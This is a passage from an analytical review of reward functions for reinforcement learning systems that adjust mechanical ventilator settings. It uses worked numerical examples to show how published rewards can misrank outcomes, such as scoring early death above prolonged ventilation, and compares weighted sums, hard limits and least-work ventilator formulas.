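The patient who dies after two days scores higher than the one who lives but needs the ventilator for 30. Both have zero ventilator-free days, so they would score the same without the time penalty. With 60% of measurements in range, each patient loses 0.4 points per hour, which comes to 19.2 points over the 48 hours before death ends the episode and 288 points over the survivor's 720 hours.

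The dying patient would still rank above the survivor if all his measurements were out of range for the full two days, with a score of −38.3 against the survivor's −40. A larger w wouldn't change this, because w is multiplied by zero for both patients. With 60% of measurements in range, the formula ranks the patient who dies after two days above every survivor who needs the ventilator for more than about 15 days. With 80% in range, the cut-off is between 22 and 23 days.

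The top two rows show a different fault, which is that the reward can favour keeping a patient on the ventilator longer. With 80% of measurements in range, a patient who comes off after six days scores 15.3, and one who comes off after a single day scores 6.1. Yousuf and colleagues acknowledge that giving a final reward at every step can favour longer episodes, but they argue that theirs avoids the problem because ventilator-free days fall to zero as the stay approaches its limit. That fall is too slow, because in the first week each extra day lowers the hourly bonus by only a thirtieth of its maximum while adding 24 more hours in which to receive it. At this weight the bonus outweighs the time penalty for patients with good readings, who are the most likely to be ready to come off.

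The formula also gives little reward for getting off the ventilator sooner. Suppose the man is heading for ten days of ventilation with his three oxygen measurements out of range and the other four in range, a weighted share of 50%. Coming off a day earlier would add 1.9 points to his return. Bringing those three measurements into range would add half a point an hour, so four hours in range would add 2 points, more than he would gain from a day less on the ventilator.

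These faults don't prove that the trained policies would harm anyone. The program chooses six settings and can't withdraw treatment or remove the breathing tube, and all three algorithms discourage actions that clinicians rarely take. The risk comes from common actions for very sick patients. If one setting tends to lead to an early death and another to survival after weeks of ventilation, the formula can give the first a higher Q-value, and a conservative algorithm wouldn't correct this if both settings appear often in the records. Nobody has reported this happening in IntelliLung, but an average return or a correlation across all patients would be unlikely to reveal it.

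A penalty for death would correct the ranking. It would have to be about 40 points in the 60% example, and 100 to guarantee that death never scores better than staying alive on the ventilator, because losing one point every hour forever adds up to 100 at this discount factor. But when the mortality reward was on that scale, the hourly physiology had almost no effect on the Q-values. The conflict arises because the formula awards points for blood gases. If the program had to keep them within limits instead, the penalty for death could be as large as necessary without making them irrelevant.

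## Rewarding hour-by-hour physiology

*Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual reason for adding step rewards, that frequent rewards make it easier to work out which actions mattered. The designer then has to decide what counts as a good hour, and different ways of scoring the same hour favour different treatments.

Suppose the man's clinicians raise his FiO2 from 0.6 to 0.8 and his saturation climbs from 87% to 90%. A range reward gives a point because 90% is within the limits. An improvement reward credits the rise of three percentage points. A penalty on the setting subtracts from the total because the FiO2 is high. If nothing changes in the next hour, the range reward gives another point, the improvement reward gives nothing, and the penalty applies again. Most published systems combine these forms.

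### Staying in range

An early range reward for ventilated patients comes from Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*. Their program tried to learn when to take patients off the ventilator. Every ten minutes it chose whether the patient should be on the machine and which of four levels of sedation to give. For each vital sign v, the reward included:

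C₁ × [S(v − lower limit) − S(v − upper limit) + ½] − C₂ × max(0, |change in v| ÷ v − 0.2)

S is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero, so the first part is high between the limits and falls outside them. The second part penalizes any change of more than 20% between readings. Other terms reward removing the breathing tube and penalize time on the ventilator, reinserting the tube, and removing it when FiO2, PEEP or saturation is outside set limits.

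This reward favours steady vital signs and prompt removal of the tube once the patient meets the criteria. It penalises sudden changes in either direction, so a fall in heart rate from 150 to 110 lowers the reward even though the patient is better off.

The smooth edge also penalizes some measurements much more than others. When the respiratory rate climbs from 25 to 35, past the limit of 30, the bracket falls by almost a full point. If pH enters the formula in its ordinary units, a fall from 7.4 to 7.1, which is severe acidosis, lowers the bracket by less than a tenth of a point, because the logistic function needs a change of several units to get from 0 to 1. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their policies were considerably sensitive to the weights on the terms.

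Chang and Kuo modelled their reward on this one. For each hour on the ventilator, the program earns up to 1 point for three vital signs in range and loses 1 point for the time spent, so even a perfect hour earns nothing overall and the program can't gain points by prolonging treatment. Meeting the criteria for removing the tube earns 10 points, and failing to meet them loses 10. If the program picks an action that clinicians never took with similar patients, it loses another 10 and the simulation ends.

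That last rule has a flaw like the one in IntelliLung's formula. Each hour that a patient has one vital sign in range subtracts two thirds of a point. Ending the simulation subtracts at most 20 points, the same as 30 such hours, and an episode can last 120 hours. For a patient who is unlikely to recover, an unprecedented action can therefore score better than continued treatment.

*Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined a reward for survival to hospital discharge with rewards for keeping oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure within target ranges. The blood pressure term can lower the total reward when PEEP improves oxygenation but reduces blood pressure too far.

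#### A sloping edge

IntelliLung's range reward gives no credit for raising a saturation from 70% to 87%. Ward, Asmar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Control of Mechanical Ventilators with Learned Respiratory Dynamics*, avoid this by making the loss grow with distance from the range:

Reward = points in range − loss per unit × distance outside the range

They tested several controllers on 100 simulated ARDS patients, each ventilated for 48 hours with new settings every half hour. These are the values for a 30-year-old woman:

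| Marker | Range | Points in range | Loss per unit outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation | 88–95% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| PaO2 | 75–95 mmHg | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Respiratory rate | 12–18 breaths/min | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Time breathing in ÷ time breathing out | 0.3–0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Plateau pressure | 0–30 cmH2O | 1 | 4 |
| pH | 7.30–7.45 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart rate | 74–81 beats/min | 1 | 4 |

The size of a per-unit penalty depends heavily on the unit of measurement. A heart rate of 100 is 19 beats per minute above the range and loses 76 points. A pH of 7.00, which can be fatal, is 0.3 below the range and loses 0.3 points. A controller that maximised this sum would let the pH fall to 7.00 to slow a racing heart by one beat per minute.

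The results suggest the same problem. One controller simulated 32 sequences of settings two hours ahead and chose the best. It earned slightly more reward than the ARDSnet protocol, a set of written rules from the group that ran ARMA. But it kept pH in range 86% of the time, compared with 89% under the protocol, and it matched or trailed the protocol on every other marker except heart rate (83% against 82%). A one-point difference is too small to prove that the heart-rate weight was responsible. Ward and colleagues conclude that the reward and the health goals were misaligned.

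The plateau-pressure term, the only one in the table that limits pressure on the lung, made no difference. Every controller kept plateau pressure in range for all 48 hours. Even the controller that chose settings at random did so, because its inspiratory pressure never exceeded 30 cmH2O. Any extra protection for the lung had to come from a penalty on the settings.

### Charging for the setting itself

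Ward's team subtract a charge for each of six settings (FiO2, inspiratory pressure, inspiratory time, rate, PEEP and how fast the pressure rises):

Charge = weight × (setting − lowest allowed) ÷ (highest allowed − lowest allowed)

This favours the mildest settings that keep the markers in range. It also weights changes in different settings against each other without regard to how much harm they do. With equal weights and the limits that the random controller used, raising the man's FiO2 from 0.6 to 0.8 adds a penalty of 0.20, and raising his PEEP from 10 to 14 adds 0.17. If the allowed range for PEEP were narrower, the PEEP increase would carry the larger penalty.

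Lee, Mahendra and Aswani (2025), in *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation*, use fixed penalties together with an improvement reward. Their system learns from 10,739 episodes in MIMIC-III, in four-hour steps for up to 72 hours, and chooses tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2. Its reward at each step is:

Reward = change in SpO2 − 0.375 if tidal volume is at least 10 mL/kg − 0.75 if FiO2 is at least 0.6

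The change in SpO2 counts toward the reward only if the readings before and after are both below 95%, since too much oxygen can also do harm. The reward has no term for survival or carbon dioxide.

For the man at 87%, a rise to 94% would earn 7 points and a rise to 96% would earn nothing. That discourages overshooting, as Lee and colleagues intended. However, a fall from 96% to 80% also brings no penalty. Only 13% of their patients started at 95% or below, so the program could at first let saturation drop in most patients without being penalized.

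Each penalty is either on or off, which makes the weights easier to choose, but its size doesn't depend on how far a setting is above or below the limit. The man's FiO2 is already 0.6, so the 0.75 penalty applies now and would be no larger at an FiO2 of 1.0. His tidal volume could rise from 6 to almost 10 mL/kg without a penalty, although that would raise his driving pressure from 12 to nearly 20 cmH2O. The reward doesn't penalize PEEP at any level.

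The program also earns points for better saturation only once, when the saturation rises, but loses points for high FiO2 at every step. If the man needed an FiO2 of 0.6 or more to stay at 94%, the penalties would cancel the 7 points in about a day and a half. If he needed it for longer, the program would score higher by leaving him at 87% on less oxygen.

Lee's team estimated the effect of the penalties by simulating each policy with a model that averages what happened to similar patients in the records. The last column covers only patients whose saturation ended below 95%.

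| Policy | Steps with breaths of at least 10 mL/kg | Steps with FiO2 of at least 0.6 | Mean change in SpO2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of clinicians | 24.2% | 25.6% | −0.47 |
| Neural network, no penalties | 15.6% | 37.7% | +0.04 |
| Neural network, with penalties | 0.8% | 11.8% | +0.63 |
| Decision tree, no penalties | 0.9% | 99.3% | No such patients |
| Decision tree, with penalties | 0% | 0% | −1.87 |

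The penalties reduced the use of the settings they applied to. With a penalty of less than one saturation point, the decision tree went from setting a high FiO2 at almost every step to never setting one, even for patients who were short of oxygen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the trees less effective for patients who need aggressive settings.

The neural network's gain of 0.63 points is much weaker evidence, because only 0.13% of its simulated episodes ended below 95%. If the comparison used the full test set of about 2,150 episodes, that is about three patients.

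### Rewarding improvement

DeepVent, the conservative Q-learning system in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, rewards changes in APACHE II. Intensive care units use this score to measure how far a patient's condition is from normal, and a higher score means a sicker patient. At every four-hour step before the final reward of plus or minus 1 for survival:

Step reward = (current score − next score) ÷ range of the score

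The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would give a reward when patients get worse. This is presumably a misprint, because the text describes a reward for improvement.

Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, who built DeepVent, removed FiO2 and respiratory rate from the score so that the program wouldn't be rewarded for choosing normal-looking settings when a patient needed something else. They also dropped hematocrit because too many values were missing. That leaves temperature, blood pressure, heart rate, pH, sodium, potassium, creatinine, white cell count and level of consciousness. None of these measures oxygen or the load on the lung, and a ventilator has little influence on sodium or white cells over four hours. Much of the reward at each step is therefore noise for judging the ventilator settings.

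The discount factor makes this noise matter more. The team tried five values and settled on 0.75 per step, which over the 18 steps of a 72-hour episode shrinks the reward for survival from 1 to about 0.0075. At the start, the difference between living and dying is therefore worth 0.015. The modified score spans roughly 44 points, so a one-point improvement in the first four hours, which a slightly better blood test can produce, is worth 0.023, more than the difference between living and dying.

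DeepVent nevertheless did well when the team estimated returns from survival alone. The estimated returns were 0.743 with the step reward, 0.729 without it and 0.502 for the clinicians. These values imply a discount factor much closer to 1, because at 0.75 a 72-hour episode could not return more than 0.0075. The evaluation therefore measured something close to survival, which had very little weight in training. The step reward raised the estimated return by 0.014, equivalent to less than one percentage point of survival.

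#### Adding driving pressure

*Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues, adds lung protection to this scheme. They share the IntelliLung team's doubts about rewarding survival and add that it reveals nothing about early lung injury. Their system works in two-hour steps and keeps the final reward of plus or minus 1. The step reward is:

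0.5 × fall in APACHE II ÷ highest APACHE II + 0.5 × fall in driving pressure ÷ highest driving pressure

Each maximum is the highest value in the dataset. If the maximum driving pressure were 40 cmH2O, a fall of 4 cmH2O would earn 0.05, which without discounting equals the reward for a 2.5 percentage point increase in the chance of survival. Because the weights are equal, two changes that are the same fraction of their maximums earn the same credit, whether or not they matter equally to the patient.

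An improvement reward has an advantage over a range reward because its total doesn't grow with time on the ventilator. Rises in driving pressure cancel falls, so the undiscounted sum of the driving-pressure term can never exceed 0.5. IntelliLung's hourly points accumulate for as long as the patient is ventilated.

The weak point is how Yu's team measure driving pressure. Their patients were on pressure control, where the ventilator delivers a set pressure and the size of the breath depends on the lung. Their data lack direct measurements of plateau pressure, so the team use peak pressure minus PEEP. But the program chooses both the inspiratory pressure and PEEP, so it largely sets the number it is rewarded for.

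Suppose the man is on pressure control at 12 cmH2O above PEEP and his compliance improves from 35 to 50 mL/cmH2O. His breaths grow from 420 to 600 mL, but the driving-pressure term stays at zero. On volume control at 420 mL, the same improvement would have lowered his driving pressure to 8.4 cmH2O and earned a reward. The term is meant to track the condition of the lung, but under pressure control it acts more like a penalty on the pressure setting.

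Yu's team also left the ventilator settings out of the state. A pressure of 15 cmH2O is an improvement for a patient who was on 20 and a deterioration for one who was on 10. The program has to distinguish those two patients using only their vital signs and laboratory results.

### Shaping without changing the goal

A reward for improvement may change which treatment is best, or it may only help the program find the best treatment sooner. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the difference in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), in response to cases where an extra reward that looked helpful had backfired. In one case, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal earned points for moving closer and lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles.

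Their solution is potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a potential, Φ, which can be any number that seems to reflect how promising the state is. The extra reward at each step is then:

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

When the program adds up these rewards with discounting, it adds and subtracts each intermediate potential once, leaving only the potential of the starting state and the discounted potential of the final one. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the total depends only on where the patient started, which no action can change, so the extra reward does not change the best policy. The three also proved that no other form of extra reward that depends only on the states and actions can guarantee this in every environment.

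If the potential is the negative of the driving pressure, the shaping reward is the current driving pressure minus γ times the next one. DeepVent and Yu's system both reward this difference without the γ.

The table compares three patients whose driving pressure starts at 18 cmH2O and ends at 12. The last column adds up how far each reading was above 15.

| Driving pressures | Plain fall, no discount | Plain fall, γ = 0.99 | Plain fall, γ = 0.75 | Shaping, γ = 0.99 | Total above 15 |
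|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 12, 12, 12 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.36 | 3 |
| 18, 12, 18, 12 | 6 | 5.94 | 4.88 | 6.36 | 6 |
| 18, 18, 18, 12 | 6 | 5.88 | 3.38 | 6.36 | 9 |

Without discounting, the plain difference gives all three patients the same score, although the last one spent three times as long at 18 as the first. With discounting, a fall counts for more if it comes earlier. With a discount factor of 0.99 and two-hour steps, delaying the fall by a day reduces its reward by only 11%.

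The effect arises because the plain difference equals the shaping reward minus (1 − γ) times the next driving pressure. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the plain difference therefore includes a hidden penalty of 1% of that pressure at every step, and with 0.75 the penalty is 25%. A designer who adjusts the discount factor to make training more stable also changes how heavily the reward penalizes high pressure.

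Potential-based shaping has no such side effect, but it also can't add a goal. If the only other reward is for survival, the optimal policy lowers driving pressure only where doing so improves survival. Yu's team wanted to protect the lung from injury that doesn't show up in survival, so they needed a reward that changes which treatment is best.

The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy, and a program learning from limited records may end up with a different one. It requires a potential that depends only on the state, so adding the missing γ to Yu's formula wouldn't secure it as long as the state leaves out the ventilator settings.

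Lee's reward has the same fault as the bicycle reward. If a patient's saturation falls from 96% to 90%, rises to 94% and then returns to 96%, only the rise from 90% to 94% counts, so the program earns 4 points even though the patient ends where he began. The policies show no sign of having exploited this, since nearly all the simulated episodes ended above 95%.

### Charging for exposure

If injury builds up over time, a reward meant to prevent it should charge for every hour at high pressure. A simple version subtracts, at each step:

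k × max(0, driving pressure − 15)

Here k is a weight. The last column of the table gives the total penalty for k = 1, which is three times as large for the patient whose pressure fell late as for the one whose pressure fell at once. Lee's penalties work partly like this, because they apply at every step, but they count only the time above a limit and not how far above it. Ward's plateau-pressure term counts both, but no controller ever exceeded the term's limit. How injury depends on pressure and time in patients is unknown, so a penalty that rises in a straight line above 15 is only a rough guess.

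Like IntelliLung's time penalty, an exposure penalty stops at death, so the penalty for death must be large enough to balance it. At 18 cmH2O and k = 1, the man would lose 3 points an hour, and the penalty for death would have to be 300 points instead of 100. Penalizing the total also gives the worst scores to patients with the stiffest lungs, however well the program treats them, which makes the effect of the program's choices harder to identify.

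### Mechanical power as the objective

Mechanical power works well as an exposure penalty because its sum over time is a physical quantity, the total energy the ventilator has delivered. At 20.7 J/min, the man receives about 30 kJ a day.

No published learned policy appears to include mechanical power in its reward. This may be partly because the records often lack a plateau pressure and because its formula changes with the control mode.

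The nearest equivalent is a ventilator mode with hand-written rules. Becher, Adelmeier and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive mechanical ventilation with automated minimization of mechanical power*, tested a mode called AVM2. Clinicians choose the minute ventilation, and the machine finds the combination of rate and tidal volume that minimises inspiratory power:

Inspiratory power = rate × tidal volume × inspiratory pressure above PEEP

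The comparison mode was an older one that uses Otis' equation, which finds the breathing pattern that takes the least work. The equation assumes the smooth rise and fall of pressure in natural breathing, but these ventilators apply a nearly constant pressure throughout each breath. Twenty patients, ten of them with ARDS, spent an hour on each mode in random order.

| Measurement (mean) | Otis' equation | AVM2 |
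|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Rate (breaths/min) | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| Driving pressure (cmH2O) | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| Total mechanical power (J/min) | 18.6 | 16.8 |
| PaO2/FiO2 (mmHg) | 291 | 270 |
| PaCO2 (mmHg) | 38.4 | 39.1 |

AVM2 lowered both driving pressure and mechanical power, with no clear change in carbon dioxide. Oxygenation got slightly worse, as it did with small breaths in ARMA, and compliance also fell, probably because larger breaths keep more of the lung open. An hour is long enough to show these effects but far too short to show whether the patients' lungs were damaged less.

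The objective leaves out PEEP, and clinicians kept PEEP fixed throughout; both choices matter. For the third example patient, at a PaCO2 of 40 mmHg, total power is lowest with breaths of about 0.55 L. If the formula leaves out PEEP but keeps airway resistance, the best breath shrinks to 0.41 L, or just under 6 mL/kg, at about 17 breaths a minute. Counting PEEP favours fewer, larger breaths because each breath takes extra work against it.

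A program that also controlled PEEP could reduce total power more directly by lowering PEEP. Becher and colleagues suggest that staff might raise PEEP in severely hypoxaemic patients to make up for the lost oxygenation, and note that this could increase total mechanical power. A reward based on total power would then penalise the higher PEEP, while one based on inspiratory power would ignore the added PEEP even if it overstretched the lung.

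## Setting the balance between gas exchange and lung injury

When a reward scores both blood gases and the load on the lung, its designers must decide how much worse one may get in exchange for an improvement in the other. They usually set this trade-off with a weight, a number that multiplies one of the terms. Small changes in the weight can have large effects on the patient.

### A weight is a price

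Suppose the third example patient, with a predicted weight of 70 kg and a compliance of 30 mL/cmH2O, gets breaths of 0.35 L. Each breath takes 0.71 J. The carbon dioxide equation ties the breathing rate to PaCO2, so the patient's mechanical power in J/min is about 617 ÷ PaCO2. A designer who wants low power without too much carbon dioxide might have the program minimise:

617 ÷ PaCO2 + λ × (PaCO2 − 40)

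for any PaCO2 of at least 40 mmHg. Letting PaCO2 rise by 1 mmHg saves about 617 ÷ PaCO2² of power and adds λ to the penalty. The program stops where the two are equal, at a PaCO2 of √(617 ÷ λ).

| λ | PaCO2 (mmHg) | Rate (breaths/min) | Power (J/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 40 | 22 | 15.4 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 17 | 12.3 |
| 0.17 | 60 | 14 | 10.3 |
| 0.10 | 79 | 11 | 7.8 |

λ is the amount of power, in J/min, that the program will add to bring PaCO2 down by 1 mmHg. Clinicians don't use that unit, and no trial has measured what the exchange is worth. Yet dividing λ by four doubles the patient's PaCO2, from a normal value to one that would push the pH below 7.20 in someone with normal bicarbonate. A designer could easily try both values of λ without realising how different they are.

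The same λ also leads to different PaCO2 levels in different patients. If a fever raises carbon dioxide production from 200 to 300 mL/min, a program with a λ of 0.17 lets PaCO2 settle at 74 mmHg instead of 60. Some increase is reasonable, because lowering PaCO2 by each mmHg now takes more power, but a fever does not make acidosis safer. Raising PEEP from 10 to 14 cmH2O also adds to the power of every breath, so the program slows the breathing and PaCO2 settles at 66 mmHg, although the extra PEEP does not make carbon dioxide less harmful.

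The shape of the penalty also matters. A designer could square the distance from 40 mmHg, so that each further mmHg adds more to the penalty than the last. If the weight still gave 60 mmHg in the original patient, the fever would raise PaCO2 to 65 mmHg instead of 74.

A designer might ask clinicians what PaCO2 they would accept in a typical patient, then calculate the λ that produces it. This is much better than guessing λ, but because the clinicians' answer determines λ, the designer could instead use that answer directly as a limit on PaCO2.

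### Keeping every undominated option

Designers can put off deciding how to weigh the measures against each other by having the program discard only settings that are dominated by another. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The settings that remain form the Pareto front. At a PaCO2 of 40 mmHg, the third patient's driving pressure and power are both higher with breaths of 0.63 L than with breaths of 0.55 L, so the program can discard the larger breath. Below 0.55 L, reducing breath size further lowers driving pressure but raises power, so no setting in that range dominates another.

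This method requires the designer to know only which measures matter and which direction is better, but it leaves much undecided. Breaths of 0.28 to 0.55 L range from 4 to nearly 8 mL/kg, which covers most of the range that clinicians argue about. Adding another measure usually makes it harder to discard any option. Somebody still has to choose among the remaining options, possibly every hour. *Transparent decision support for mechanical ventilation using visualization of clinical preferences* (Rees, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) describes decision support that displays the preferences involved, which at least lets the person making the trade-off see it.

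Recommending a separate range for each setting, as the adviser that Theilen and colleagues are studying does, can create new risks. Suppose an adviser turned the third patient's options, which run from 16 breaths of 0.42 L to 33 breaths of 0.28 L, into one range for rate and another for tidal volume. A clinician could then stay within both ranges but choose a combination that was not among the original options, such as 33 breaths of 0.42 L, which gives a power of 30 J/min and a PaCO2 of 19 mmHg, or 16 breaths of 0.28 L, which gives a PaCO2 of 83 mmHg.

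Comparing the undominated settings also shows that a weighted sum can't select all of them. In Chikhani's virtual patients, each increase in PEEP lowered both lung strain and oxygen delivery, so none of the five levels dominates another. Suppose a program maximises oxygen delivery minus a penalty for every 0.01 of strain. It chooses a PEEP of 0 if the penalty is below 4 mL/min, 5 if it is between 4 and about 8.5, and 20 if it is higher, so it never chooses the other two levels.

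No weight on strain makes the program choose a PEEP of 10 or 15 cmH2O. Going from 5 to 10 gives up 60 mL/min of oxygen to reduce strain by only 0.04, and any weight large enough to justify that trade gives 20 a higher reward than 10. Rounding could explain the result for 15, which is close, but not the one for 10. A tiny change in the weight could therefore move a patient's PEEP by 15 cmH2O.

### Limits and strict priority

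With hard limits, the designer sets the worst acceptable value of one measure and the program optimises another within that limit. The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the policy must maximise the expected return from a reward while keeping the expected total of some other quantity below a limit. Many algorithms do this by adjusting λ themselves, raising it when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit. For a PaCO2 limit of 60 mmHg, such an algorithm would arrive at a λ of 0.17 for the third patient and 0.26 for the same patient with the fever.

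A limit on an expected value constrains the average across patients, so it may not protect each one. Suppose half the patients have the fever and the program applies the same penalty weight to everyone. It can hold the average PaCO2 at 60 with the feverish half at 66 and the others at 54. To protect each patient, the designer has to remove unsafe actions in every state. That is easy for settings the program controls directly, such as tidal volume and PEEP. But PaCO2 and saturation result from the settings, so the program has to predict them and may be wrong.

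It is hard to know where a measure becomes unacceptable, which is necessary for choosing a limit. But clinicians already work with limits such as a driving pressure of 15 cmH2O, and they can debate whether 15 is right, which they can't do for a λ of 0.17. Limits also don't distinguish between the values inside them, so driving pressures of 6 and 14.9 cmH2O would count the same unless the program were also designed to favor the lower one.

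Strict priority requires even less of the designer, who only has to rank the aims. The program optimizes the top aim and uses the next one to break ties. If survival comes first and driving pressure second, a setting with an estimated survival of 84.1% beats one with 84.0%, even if its driving pressure is much higher. Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so the second aim would hardly ever affect the choice.

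One remedy is to treat nearly equal estimates as ties. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (Templin, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that learn a set of near-equivalent actions instead of a single best one and leave the final choice to a clinician or patient. This suits ventilation because neighbouring settings often have almost the same Q-value, and the clinician could pick the one with the lowest driving pressure. But the tolerance for ties also sets a trade-off between survival and driving pressure. If survival estimates within one percentage point count as ties, the program may give up as much as one point of estimated survival for a lower driving pressure.

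#### When no setting meets every limit

Suppose the man's pneumonia worsens until his compliance is 20 mL/cmH2O, and a fever raises his carbon dioxide production to 250 mL/min. The program limits driving pressure to 15 cmH2O, PaCO2 to 55 mmHg, and the rate to 30 breaths a minute so that he has time to exhale. The driving pressure limit caps his breaths at 300 mL, of which 200 mL is dead space. At 30 breaths a minute, his PaCO2 settles at 72 mmHg. Lowering it to 55 mmHg would require a driving pressure of 16.5 cmH2O or a rate of 39 breaths a minute.

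If all three limits are absolute and no setting satisfies them all, the program has no permitted action and falls back on whatever default its programmers left in place. They could instead penalize each unit over a limit, which again requires choosing weights, but only for patients outside the limits. They could also rank the limits and have the program relax the least important first. The right order varies between patients. For someone with raised pressure in the skull, the program should relax the carbon dioxide limit last. Either way, the program should call a clinician.

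*The “respiratory envelope”, an aviation-inspired framework for patient tailored mechanical ventilation* (Meuwese, Oppersma and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits that change with the patient. The idea comes from the flight envelope, the region of speed, altitude and load in which an aircraft can fly safely. The respiratory envelope has twelve dimensions, including tidal volume, driving pressure, PEEP, compliance, right heart function and time. Gas exchange sets the smallest safe breath and the risk of injury sets the largest. When stiff lungs leave little room between the two, staff can make more by accepting a higher PaCO2 or using a machine to remove carbon dioxide outside the body.

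This describes the man's situation better than three fixed numbers do, but the boundaries are hard to find. Test pilots start from a point they know to be safe and cautiously fly towards the edge, which nobody can do with a patient. Meuwese and colleagues propose calculating the boundaries with physiological models and then checking them against observational data. They acknowledge that the cut-off values are still unknown.

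### Testing policies under six weights

Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, accepted that nobody knows the right weight and looked for policies that do well under several. Their program chose PEEP and FiO2 every hour for patients with COVID-19 in Dutch intensive care units. Its reward has two parts:

Reward = w × hourly reward + final reward

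The hourly part scores the PaO2/FiO2 ratio and dead space. The team estimated dead space from the difference between carbon dioxide levels in arterial blood and in exhaled gas. A ratio above 300 earns 3 points. A ventilated patient whose ratio is stable between 150 and 300 earns 1 point, and one whose ratio is stable below 150 loses 1. The final part scores survival, length of stay and where the patient goes afterwards. Leaving intensive care within three days earns 150 points, and going home from hospital earns another 150.

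Changes of more than 20% also earn or lose points. As printed in *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, the rules subtract a point when the ratio rises and can add one when dead space rises, both of which are backwards. They make sense if the team calculated change as the old value minus the new one, but the supplement doesn't define change.

The team set w to 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8. At 8, thirteen hours with a ratio above 300 are worth 312 points before discounting, more than the 300 points for a short stay and a return home. At 0.25, it takes 400 hours with a ratio above 300 to reach 300 points, longer than the average admission of 12.8 days. The six rewards therefore range from favoring mostly outcomes to favoring mostly oxygenation.

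Roggeveen and colleagues trained 69,120 models on 70% of 1,118 admissions and derived two policies from each. One always chooses the action with the highest Q-value. The other, which they call "king-knight", can change PEEP and FiO2 by only one category at a time. This prevents sudden jumps, but because the policy acts hourly, it could still raise PEEP from the lowest of the four categories to the highest in three hours.

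Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 scored well at first. The team then scored these under the five weightings not used in training, a procedure they call cross off-policy evaluation, and 44% did poorly. This is good evidence that a policy can look excellent only because its designers graded it with the reward they trained it on. Chang and Kuo's benchmark has a similar weakness. They trained seven algorithms under five versions of their reward and report that some beat clinicians at meeting the criteria for removing the breathing tube, but their reward gives 10 points for meeting those criteria.

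Passing the cross-evaluation is weaker evidence about a policy than failing it. The six weightings vary the balance between oxygenation and outcomes, but the reward contains no tidal volume, driving pressure or mechanical power, so it reflects lung injury only through those outcomes. Roggeveen and colleagues say that their method requires each part of the reward to be clinically desirable by itself. The PaO2/FiO2 ratio doesn't meet that requirement, since the ARMA patients with the higher ratio died more often. A policy that used high PEEP to improve the ratio, as ART did, might pass under all six weightings. The evaluations also all use the same 335 or so test admissions, so a policy that happens to suit those patients has an advantage in every evaluation.

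The team also examined the behaviour of the best policies directly. One model scored well throughout but gave unusually low values to a PEEP of 10 to 14 cmH2O with an FiO2 of 80 to 100%, a combination that a severely ill patient may need. Roggeveen and colleagues say that this bias, which none of the six weightings had revealed, could disqualify the model from clinical use.

### Ventilators with a written objective

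Commercial ventilators chose tidal volume by formula long before anyone trained a program to do it. In adaptive support ventilation (ASV), the mode on which INTELLiVENT-ASV builds, the clinician sets a target for minute ventilation and the ventilator finds the rate and tidal volume that meet it with the least work. Because the clinician sets the gas exchange requirement and the ventilator minimises work within it, the mode needs no weight to trade one against the other.

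The least-work formula comes from a study of natural breathing that Otis and colleagues published in 1950. Slow breathing requires large breaths, which take a lot of work to stretch the lungs. Fast breathing spends more work on pushing gas through the airways and in and out of dead space. If the flow rises and falls smoothly, like a sine wave, the work per minute is lowest at:

Rate = (√(1 + 4π²τ × VA ÷ VD) − 1) ÷ (2π²τ)

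VA is the ventilation that gets past the dead space, in litres per second, and VD is the dead space in litres. The time constant τ is airway resistance multiplied by compliance, and describes how quickly the lungs fill and empty. The rate is in breaths per second.

In 1960 Mead proposed that the body minimises the force of breathing instead of the work. For the same smooth flow, the peak force is lowest at:

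Rate = ∛(VA ÷ (4π²τ² × VD))

Later versions of ASV also use a least-force criterion, which favours smaller breaths. The table applies each formula separately to the third patient at a PaCO2 of 40 mmHg, with an airway resistance of 10 cmH2O per litre per second, and then repeats the calculation with stiffer lungs.

| Compliance (mL/cmH2O) | Objective | Rate (breaths/min) | Tidal volume (L) | Driving pressure (cmH2O) |
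|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Least work | 16 | 0.42 | 14 |
| 30 | Least force | 31 | 0.29 | 10 |
| 20 | Least work | 18 | 0.39 | 19 |
| 20 | Least force | 40 | 0.26 | 13 |

The formula that minimizes work gives breaths almost 50% larger than the one that minimizes force. When the lungs stiffen, the least-work formula barely reduces breath size, so driving pressure rises to 19 cmH2O. The least-force formula keeps driving pressure at 13 cmH2O, but it requires 40 breaths a minute, which would leave many patients too little time to exhale. Commercial modes therefore add limits on pressure and rate to the formula.

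Minimising the work of breathing makes sense for a patient whose own breathing muscles may tire. When the patient is heavily sedated, the ventilator does the work, so reducing it helps only if that also reduces lung injury. The choice of formula mattered in Becher's comparison, where minimising inspiratory power gave smaller breaths than Otis' equation.

The large trial of INTELLiVENT-ASV found almost no benefit, but it tested the whole mode, including the automatic control of PEEP and oxygen, so it can't show whether one formula for breath size is better than another. Still, a written formula is much easier to check than a learned policy with thousands of parameters, because anyone can try it on a few invented patients before it is used on a real one.

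### Taking the balance from clinicians

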